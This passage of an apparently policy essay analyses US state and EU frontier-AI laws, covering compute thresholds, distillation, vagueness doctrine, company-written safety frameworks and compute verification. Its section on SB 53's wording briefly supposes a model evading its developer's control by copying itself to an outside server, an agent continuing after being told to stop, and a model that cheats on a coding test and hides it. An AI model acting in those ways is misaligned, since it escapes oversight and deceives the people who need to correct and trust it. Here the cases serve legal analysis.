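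His complaint about basic functions also misreads SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess each model, not each function. A million requests for recipes would have added nothing to a developer's duties. Rules on models and rules on their use suit different harms. A bank regulator can deal with discrimination in lending because it happens when a bank uses a model, but when a model is stolen, there is no law-abiding user to regulate.

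### How a compute threshold works

A law on models needs a test that tells a company whether the law applies, preferably before the company has spent its money. Training compute does this well, because the six-operations rule of thumb lets a developer estimate it in advance from two numbers that it has to choose anyway:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates from parameter count and dataset size that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 operations. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

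Now take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25

This model is 4% short of California's threshold. If its developer then uses another 1×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06×10^26, which is over the threshold. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to favor whatever scored well.

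SB 53 counts the later stages of training. Its definition names reinforcement learning, and Future of Privacy Forum also reads the total as cumulative. The rule matters more than it would have a few years ago. In the early days of compute thresholds, people expected the later stages to take about 1% of the total. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put that share at 10% to 20%. At those shares, a model whose first stage used between 8×10^25 and 9×10^25 operations would reach the threshold.

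When the law starts to apply depends partly on the developer's plans. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model on which it intends to use that much computing. The company in the example was a frontier developer from the first day if it had already planned the reinforcement learning, and otherwise became one later.

Other cases are harder. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the computing used to produce that text counts. Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work happens twice. Some techniques use a lot of computing and achieve nothing. Future models may keep learning after release, and a definition that included all of that learning would eventually cover almost any popular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who raise these cases, think a law can resolve them but has to do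 so clearly, and that different states may resolve them differently. Until the law is clear, a company near the threshold has a reason to choose the interpretation that keeps it below.

### How many models each threshold catches

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, the American threshold. Grok-3's estimate was 4.6×10^26. Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gave a likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. By May 2026 it was tracking three models above 10^26.

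These counts are uncertain because most developers no longer publish the size of their models or datasets. Where Epoch AI lacks those numbers, it often estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4×10^25, which is below California's threshold, but 2.2 times that figure is 1.4×10^26, which is above it. Epoch AI gave no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The uncertainty is mostly a problem for outsiders, since a developer knows what it trained.

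Three is also far fewer than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. Developers have probably trained fewer giant models than the trend implied, and probably also disclosed too little for anyone to count all the ones they did train. Money can't be the obstacle for the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while the drafters of SB 1047 had treated $100 million as a high price for a training run.

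The EU's lower threshold will catch many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. Critics cite numbers like these, and they are right that a fixed threshold soon catches models nowhere near the frontier. This matters less than it seems, because the duties fall on companies, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only a dozen developers.

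Three of the 33 models on the list are video generators (OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo), which are an odd fit for a law on catastrophic risk. They are a better example of harmless large models than the basic functions Newsom cited. The EU lets a provider argue that such a model poses no systemic risk. SB 53 has no similar procedure, though a company could argue that a video generator isn't general enough to meet the law's definition.

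### What training compute leaves out

Compute thresholds made sense when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could then see which companies were gathering the resources for a large training run, and could roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be. The rules would apply only to a few rich companies. Caputo also warned that this period seemed to be ending.

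In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It does better when given more time, but none of these laws counts the computing it uses to answer. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading ones at mathematics and coding. A paper by Microsoft researchers put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though the figure may be wrong and may have been disclosed by accident. A model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

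A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks these small models are probably below even the EU's threshold, while the original GPT-4, from 2023, is above it at an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The EU therefore places GPT-4 in the stricter tier and probably leaves out o3-mini, which is far better at the skills a hacker needs. A company can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and it is hard to see why the whole system should count as safe because each part took little compute to train.

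Distillation makes the problem worse. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate text written by a larger "teacher" model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 10 trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion parameters. Training the student takes 3×10^24 operations, or 3% of California's threshold. Counting the teacher's writing as well, at two operations per parameter for each token, would add about 8×10^24 operations and bring the total to only 11% of the threshold. The student would reach the threshold only if the compute used to train the teacher also counted, and SB 53 has no rule to that effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation as one of the ways a developer could get around a threshold. The student is usually weaker than the teacher, but whether a law about dangerous abilities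 covers it should depend on which abilities it keeps.

Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less training. In September 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Developers behind the frontier also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, and in October its *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A hacking ability that only two or three companies can offer in spring may therefore be free to download by winter, perhaps from a developer too small for the law to cover.

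The specialised models that worried Newsom are an even clearer gap. He was right about this weakness in SB 1047, and SB 53, which he signed, has it too. SB 53 applies only to a "foundation model", which must have broad training data, a general range of outputs and the ability to adapt to many tasks. A model trained only on virus genomes would fall outside that definition no matter how much computing it took. In practice, such a model would also be under the threshold, since Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none.

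A compute threshold can withstand much of this criticism because it is meant to identify which companies must do safety work, not to rank their models by danger. The companies behind o3-mini and the other strong small models mostly train very large ones too, so they are already frontier developers. But the main documents SB 53 requires cover only their frontier models. A company could release a small, dangerous model without publishing a transparency report, even though it must publish one for a larger, less dangerous model.

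### Keeping the number up to date

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold roughly every 17 months. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow, but warns that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

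People disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, the current American figure, because a growing number of models exceed the existing one. California's AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to 10^25, the current EU figure, in response to dangerous models that fall below the existing one.

California has also become more cautious about who may change the definition of a covered model. *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update it by regulation every year. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope. The legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the California Department of Technology, and only the legislature can act on them. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by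 1 January 2027. This process gives companies plenty of warning of any change, but the threshold may be out of date for years.

A floating threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would avoid the wait. In Epoch AI's central forecast, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed it, while a total of 235 would have passed 10^26 by then. But whether the law covered a developer would depend on what its rivals had trained, which they keep secret.

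### Other ways to decide who is covered

SB 53 lists what the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends a new definition. Three of the items concern predictability: whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. These are good questions to ask of any alternative to compute.

Revenue does well on all three. A company knows in January what it earned the year before, and accountants have long settled disputes about such figures. Outsiders can check the figure easily if the company is listed on a stock exchange, and less easily if it isn't. But revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a model well above 10^26 operations without California requiring a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments. The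 legislature seems to have accepted this to protect small companies, since it raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. Revenue is a reasonable test of who can afford the paperwork, but it works in SB 53 only because the law also uses a compute threshold to identify the models that might be dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than to models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because what its maker does later rarely makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. Regulators watch the bank itself because bad management can make its products risky overnight. AI companies are similar in that they change their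 models constantly, and the risk depends on their security, their staff and how their systems work together.

This approach would close the gap that left out o3-mini, since a company would have to report a dangerous new ability in any of its systems, large or small. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The approach would also cover things that aren't models, such as a secret training method that a foreign government might steal. SB 53's rules on securing weights don't mention such methods.

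The dollar threshold is the weak point, because company spending has grown faster than Ball and Ramakrishnan expected. They thought it would change far more slowly than models do, so that lawmakers would seldom have to revise the threshold. Epoch AI has since found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, nearly as fast as training compute. In 2023 the company spent $433 million on compute, less than half of the proposed threshold. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending $1 billion about every nine days. Some of that money paid for serving customers, so a company would have to separate research from the rest of its business and might do so in whatever way suited it. The sample definition also depends on whether the company aims at reasoning comparable to typical human cognition, which is vague enough for lawyers to dispute for years.

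Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the fear that companies would split themselves up to stay under the limit. They argue that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking and labour law, and that with so few AI developers at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. Outsiders can also estimate which companies are large enough to be covered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for example, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution for dangerous models that spread well beyond the big companies.

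A regulator could instead name the models it considers dangerous. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's AI Act, in addition to setting a threshold, allows officials to designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. This power is the most direct answer to Newsom's first complaint, and none of the American state laws includes it. But a developer below the threshold can't be sure that officials won't designate its model, and officials must notice the danger in time, which for an open-weight model means before its release.

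US officials have already restricted frontier models without a published test. In June 2026, CSIS reports, the federal government used an export control order to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. By August, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Developers can't plan around unwritten criteria as they can around a threshold of 10^26 operations, even if that number is a poor one.

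Testing directly for dangerous abilities would come closest to what Newsom seemed to want, but it is also the least predictable option for developers, who would learn whether the law applied only after paying for the training. Researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out a worse problem, which is that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. That matters because the public now depends on these same companies for most of what it knows about the risks.

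SB 53 applies two tests in sequence. The first, based on compute and revenue, determines which companies must check their models for dangerous abilities. The second, based on what they find, determines which safeguards they must apply under their own frameworks. A large developer gains nothing by not looking, because it must assess its frontier models either way. But each company writes its own definition of a dangerous ability, so companies, not legislators, set the law's most important threshold.

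## Are the duties too vague to follow?

Unlike a speed limit, the main duties in SB 1047 did not set a clear line in advance. They depended on words such as "reasonable" and "materially", which a judge or jury would have applied after something had gone wrong. Critics feared that a developer could act in good faith and still end up in court. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid much of this problem, partly because they require less of developers.

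### The disputed phrases

Most of the disputed terms in SB 1047 appeared in one requirement. The version the California Legislature passed required a safety protocol with protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The developer had to write the protocol before training began, when it could not yet know what the model would be able to do.

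A developer also could not know how a jury would judge its care. The bill listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. But these were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could do well on all four and still lose. The comparison with other companies would also have been little help to the developer of the most powerful model.

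"Unreasonable risk" is close to circular. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide that defends the bill, explains it as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Lawyers have a more useful version, which the American judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss if the accident happens, and P is how much the precaution lowers the chance of the accident. If a disaster would cost $600 million, a $20 million safeguard is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in thirty. But nobody has a reliable value for P. One competent team might estimate that the safeguard lowers the chance by one in ten and another by one in a thousand, so the second team would leave it out.

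The bill did not define "materially enabled", so a developer could not know how much help from its model would be too much. "Critical harm" was clearer, because the bill described specific disasters. But it did not say how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and the last item on its list covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which a developer could not test for because the bill did not name them.

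In SB 53, the California Legislature replaced "mass casualties" with a number, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and raised the damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion. But a "catastrophic risk" must also be "foreseeable and material", and the law sets no minimum probability. A developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster can't tell from the text whether that risk is material.

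SB 53's wording on loss of control is looser still. One kind of catastrophic risk involves a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That surely covers a model that copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there, but it is unclear whether it covers an agent that keeps working for ten minutes after its user tells it to stop. The danger must still be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which excludes most trivial cases, but the developer has to imagine how a small evasion might grow.

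The duty to report a model that deceives its developer raises a similar difficulty. It does not apply during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Suppose a model cheats on an ordinary coding test and hides it. The exception doesn't apply because nobody designed the test to provoke deception. The developer must then decide whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", although the law gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

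SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident in two different ways. In the main chapter, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while in the chapter on whistleblowers, property damage is enough. If thieves used stolen weights to commit a $300 million fraud, the theft would be a critical safety incident only under the whistleblower chapter.

The EU's term, "systemic risk", is the broadest. Article 3 of the AI Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Help with a biological weapon clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that made millions of people lonelier might qualify too. A provider could not tell from the Act alone which of these effects it had to study.

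### One attack under two definitions

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to break into an electricity company's control systems. The power is off for a week, the damage comes to $600 million, and nobody is hurt.

SB 1047 set its threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at $500 million, so the attack is large enough. The model must also have carried out the attack or given "precise instructions" for it. If the attacker ran code the model wrote and followed the model's steps, that condition is probably met. If the model only explained how such control systems work, it probably isn't, although the Attorney General could still have argued that the attack was one of the "other grave harms".

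The location and type of loss matter too. Infrastructure was critical only if losing it would have a debilitating effect "in the state", so an attack on a power company in Maine might not count. The bill also did not define "damage". If an attack causes $100 million in repairs and $500 million in lost business, whether it meets the $500 million threshold depends on whether lost business is damage. The threshold itself would have changed, because the bill adjusted it for inflation every year from 2026. At 3% inflation it would pass $600 million in 2032, and the same attack would then fall below it even if lost business counted.

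SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover the attack, because the damage is below $1 billion and a person directed the model. The legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible catastrophic risk, but the definition covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A larger attack would therefore still fall outside the definition if a human hacker kept control of the model and nobody was hurt.

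| Attack on critical infrastructure in California, with no injuries | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A person follows the model's precise instructions and does $600 million of damage | Counts | Does not count: too small, and a person directed it |
| A person follows the model's precise instructions and does $1.2 billion of damage | Counts | Does not count: a person directed it |
| The model acts without oversight and does $600 million of damage | Counts | Does not count: too small |
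| The model acts without oversight and does $1.2 billion of damage | Counts | Counts |

These answers are mostly clear, and SB 53's are clearer, but much of that clarity comes from leaving things out. A developer doesn't have to wonder how SB 53 treats a human hacker with an expert assistant, because the definition doesn't cover that case.

SB 53 also leaves some cases unclear. If an attacker chooses a target and then leaves the model to work alone overnight, it is hard to say whether choosing the target is meaningful oversight. Ten attacks that each cause $120 million in damage might be one incident or ten. SB 1047 dealt with that by counting a "series of cyberattacks", but SB 53 requires "a single incident".

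It can also be unclear whether a developer must report an incident. The duty is to report, within 15 days, harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model acting alone does $600 million of damage when $2 billion was foreseeable. The developer could conclude that the risk has materialised, only less severely than it might have, or that it hasn't, because the catastrophe in the definition never happened.

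Causation is difficult under both texts. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. That test works well for an amateur who could have done nothing alone, but badly for a skilled team that would have succeeded anyway, in a month instead of two days. It also works badly if the attacker had three equally good models to choose from, since each developer could say that the attacker would have used another.

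SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find elsewhere. *My takes on SB 1047* points out that this exclusion is narrower than one for all public information. If the model's information came from a conference paper that only a specialist would find or understand, the developer might still have been responsible for the harm.

SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person, and its exclusion covers information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This makes the exclusion wider for conference papers but narrower for information from other AI systems. A developer can't point to a small free model that gave the same instructions, as it could have under SB 1047, which ruled out only covered models as alternative sources. SB 53 also replaces "materially enabled" with "materially contribute", which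 is no easier to measure. A court would have to decide whether the model that saved the skilled team a month contributed enough.

### Developers already owe reasonable care

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that its main standard, reasonable care, was not new. Under negligence law, anyone whose carelessness causes foreseeable harm, including an AI company, may already have to pay for it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that the bill largely clarified what reasonable care means for frontier developers. Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, calls reasonable care the default standard in common law and stresses that the bill would not have required developers to prove their models safe or prevent every harm.

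SB 1047 made the duty more definite. Unlike negligence law, it required developers to write a protocol, name a senior person to carry it out, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A company that had done these things would have had much more to show a jury than one that had only tried to be careful.

The reply that courts have applied reasonable care for centuries is a weaker answer to an engineer, because those cases involved carriages, staircases and surgeons. A lawyer can tell a surgeon what care requires because thousands of surgeons have performed the same operation. Nobody has that kind of experience with a model that might help someone make a virus. Courts can use the precedents to work out how to approach the question, but developers still have to guess what reasonable care requires of them.

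SB 1047 also applied the standard before release, so a careless company would have broken the law even if it injured no one. It could not have faced the percentage penalties without harm or an imminent threat, which limited the cost of guessing wrong. Critics were right that a developer couldn't look up how much testing was enough, but wrong to suggest that the bill had invented an impossible duty.

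### Could a court strike these laws down?

American courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A law can be too vague because ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or because it is so loose that officials can enforce it however they like.

Courts rarely find laws that regulate business too vague. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Illinois village required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside sold records and jewellery, as well as pipes and "roach clips" for smoking cannabis. The shop asked the village's attorney which goods needed a licence. The attorney advised the owner to clear one section of the store, and Flipside sued.

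An appeals court sided with Flipside, partly because it could imagine puzzling cases, such as paper clips sold beside *Rolling Stone* magazine. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that when a law does not restrict constitutionally protected conduct, a challenge to the whole law succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. The licence rule plainly covered roach clips, so Flipside could not win by citing unclear cases such as the paper clips.

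The Seventh Circuit explained in *Record Head Corp. v. Sachen* (1982) that courts tolerate more vagueness in business laws because companies are more likely than ordinary people to know the rules of their trade and can ask officials when unsure. Rice notes in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that courts also demand less precision from civil laws than from criminal ones. According to McCarl (2014), judges routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even those with criminal penalties.

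SB 1047 would probably have survived this test. Its penalties were civil, and it applied to companies that could spend $100 million on one model. It also clearly covered some conduct. For example, a developer would have had little basis for calling "unreasonable risk" too vague if its own tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent and it released the model without safeguards.

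However, courts are stricter about vagueness when a law affects speech, and a law that makes companies publish documents may do so. In March 2026, California lost part of such a case in the Ninth Circuit, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, over a state law on children's online privacy. One provision of the law barred businesses from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. Others allowed some uses of data only for a compelling reason in "the best interests of children".

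California argued that "best interests" was a familiar standard from family law. The judges answered that a family court applies it to one child, with a detailed record of that child's life, while a website would have to apply it in advance to every child who might visit. They also thought "materially detrimental" could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. They kept both sets of restrictions on hold because NetChoice was likely to win.

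This decision gives critics of SB 1047 a better argument than most of them made in 2024. "Reasonable care" also gets much of its meaning from individual cases, after the facts are known, and the bill would have made developers apply it in advance to a model with millions of users. But companies have long had to apply that standard in advance. A car maker must take reasonable care in designing a car for drivers it will never meet, whereas no business had ever had to work out the best interests of all children. SB 1047 also dealt with mass casualties and $500 million losses rather than emotional harm. Its weakest phrase under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning is "other grave harms", though these had to be comparable to the disasters the bill listed.

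Another decision from March 2026 concerns a law more like SB 53. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve listed topics. xAI sued, arguing in part that the law did not define "dataset". Judge Jesus Bernal noted that xAI had easily used the word throughout its own complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling, which held that the list of topics probably made the duty clear enough, though further evidence could change that. The appeal was still open in July 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and others filed a brief supporting the state. SB 53 also requires developers to publish documents on listed topics, so it should be safer from a vagueness challenge than SB 1047 would have been.

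xAI has attacked the words "reasonable care" directly in a suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the company argues that the state failed to define the phrase adequately and left its Attorney General almost unlimited discretion. The argument goes against the general run of cases on business regulation. But a law can satisfy the Constitution and still be a poor guide for the people who have to follow it.

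### Why legislators write vague laws

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, because the state decides what the law requires before anyone acts. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to create, since the state has to work out in advance what to require, while a standard usually costs more to use, since every person deciding how to act, and every court judging them later, has to work that out again.

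The choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs R to create and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to create and s each time. After n uses, the rule is cheaper if

R + n × r < S + n × s

or, rearranged,

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that detailed testing rules for frontier models would cost the state $20 million to develop and $1 million per release to apply. A one-line standard would cost $1 million to write, but each release would then need $3 million of legal advice and extra testing. The detailed rules become cheaper overall at the tenth release. If testing methods change so fast that the state must rewrite the rules every year, they are cheaper only if there are at least ten releases a year. Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, which on these figures favours the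 standard.

Besides the cost of drafting a law, Kaplow considers the cost of finding out what it requires. He argues that people are more likely to behave as lawmakers intend if that cost is low. A developer that guesses wrong about what a standard requires may release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

Some critics called SB 1047 too vague, while Anthropic warned in its July 2024 letter that prescriptive rules would lock the industry into bad methods. Both complaints had some merit, but they conflict. Specifying tests and safeguards would make the law clearer but worsen the lock-in problem, and leaving them out would keep developers guessing about what it requires. Lawmakers could avoid this trade-off only by having someone else write the specifics or by dropping the duty.

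### How the wording changed

SB 1047 originally required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. Critics told legislators that this meant proving a model safe in every possible use, which Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". The draft stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but the legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care". According to Brookings, the new wording probably demanded less rigour but gave companies more legal certainty, because courts had far more experience with it.

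The legislature also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements about safety. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so some critics were wrong to claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse. The critics were right, however, that the shutdown duty was ambiguous. After an amendment in June 2024, it applied to altered copies only if the developer controlled them, but it still applied to "a covered model" without qualification. An open-weight developer could reasonably fear that it had to be able to switch off other people's computers. The final text fixed this by adding a few words that limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

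The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was essentially the release ban from SB 1047, with the same uncertainty about which risks were unreasonable. Governor Hochul objected that the law was not specific enough, and the amendment of March 2026 removed the ban.

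SB 53, which New York copied, has no such ban. Late amendments also narrowed other duties in the bill. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm, and protected statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are easier to follow, but they no longer include a release ban. Suppose a company tests a model, concludes that it could help terrorists cause mass casualties, publishes that conclusion and releases the model without safeguards. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have forbidden the release, whereas the later laws forbid it only if the company's own framework does.

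### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 has large developers, rather than the state, write the specific commitments. Each one publishes a framework and can face a penalty for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In Kaplow's terms, the company turns a standard into a rule. It knows its models better than any legislator does, and it can revise the rule when testing methods improve. Because it chose the wording, it also has little excuse for not understanding it.

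But the company also chooses how much to promise. One developer might write that it will not release a model that passes a certain test of biological knowledge until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Another might write that it will consider appropriate measures in light of all relevant factors. If both then release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards and no outside testing, the first has broken the law and may owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied.

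A lawyer who reviews a draft framework therefore has good reason to change "will" to "may", and SB 53 does little to prevent it. SB 1047 required a protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to check them. SB 53 has no equivalent and requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each of the ten listed topics. Its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its duties set no common standard for what a developer must commit to in its framework.

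Companies do have some reasons not to write empty frameworks. A company can be penalized for publishing a framework that ignores one of the ten topics, because it would not be a "compliant document". SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Leading developers had published fairly detailed frameworks before the law existed, and a company that replaced its commitments with platitudes would have to publish a justification that rivals, journalists and its own staff could read.

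But it has 30 days after the change to do so. A company could weaken a commitment, release a model that would have broken it, and explain itself almost a month later. The law is also unclear about which version binds the company during those weeks, the one on its website or the one it has adopted internally. And rules a company writes for itself can be as ambiguous as a statute. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework, and such disputes depend on how the company's wording is read.

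California could reduce the problem by restoring SB 1047's requirement that an outsider be able to tell whether a company has done what it promised. A company could still promise very little, but it would have to state its promises clearly enough for the public to compare its framework with those of its competitors.

### Meta and the European Code

In Europe the statute is general, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but this list is a much better starting point than the statute's phrase "the society as a whole".

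Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act applies to Meta's most capable models whether or not Meta signs. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. The Commission has told companies that signing will bring them less paperwork and more legal certainty. By refusing to sign, Meta left itself with the vaguer of the two texts, so uncertainty is a poor explanation for its decision.

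Kaplan's other complaint, that the Code requires more than the Act, is stronger. If he is right, signing the Code means accepting extra duties, and Meta may prefer to argue about what a broad statute requires. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on copyright or transparency. Companies often ask lawmakers for clarity, but a vague duty leaves room for a favourable interpretation, and a company with good lawyers may value that more than clarity. Relying on such an interpretation has been riskier since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers whose interpretation is wrong.

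## Can a government tell whether a developer complies?

To enforce one of these laws, an official has to know that a covered model exists, find out what its developer tested, judge whether the tests are meaningful, notice any breach, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. Critics see weaknesses at each step. Some conclude that the laws burden honest companies but do little to constrain dishonest ones, while safety advocates see the same weaknesses and ask for stronger laws.

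### Knowing that a covered model exists

Whether a law applies depends on how much compute a developer used for training, which only the developer knows for certain. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. None of them has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every large training run.

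The simplest check is the bill. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, and an inspector could turn those records into an estimate:

C = H × 3,600 × S × U

Here C is training compute, H is the number of chip-hours, S is the chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips reached in practice. Suppose a developer rented 60 million hours on chips with a top speed of 10^15. Its training compute would be 8.6×10^25 operations if U was 40%, which is below California's threshold, and 1.08×10^26 if U was 50%, which is above it. A government could use the rental invoice to catch a company that claimed to have used 10^25 operations, but not to settle a close case.

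Ansari considers billing records usable now, though they cover one cloud company at a time and miss developers that train in their own data centres, as Google does. Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tried it on a company that was disguising its work. Electricity meter readings can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or running a climate simulation.

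A count of operations recorded by the chip itself would be better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but the company built them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even on the faster schedule, regulators could not rely on them until the early 2030s.

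SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that cloud companies identify their largest customers. For now the omission does little harm, because everybody knows that OpenAI and Google train frontier models. It matters more when a company trains a model for its own staff and never announces it. SB 53 covers that model too, but the state may learn about it only from the company.

### Knowing what the developer tested

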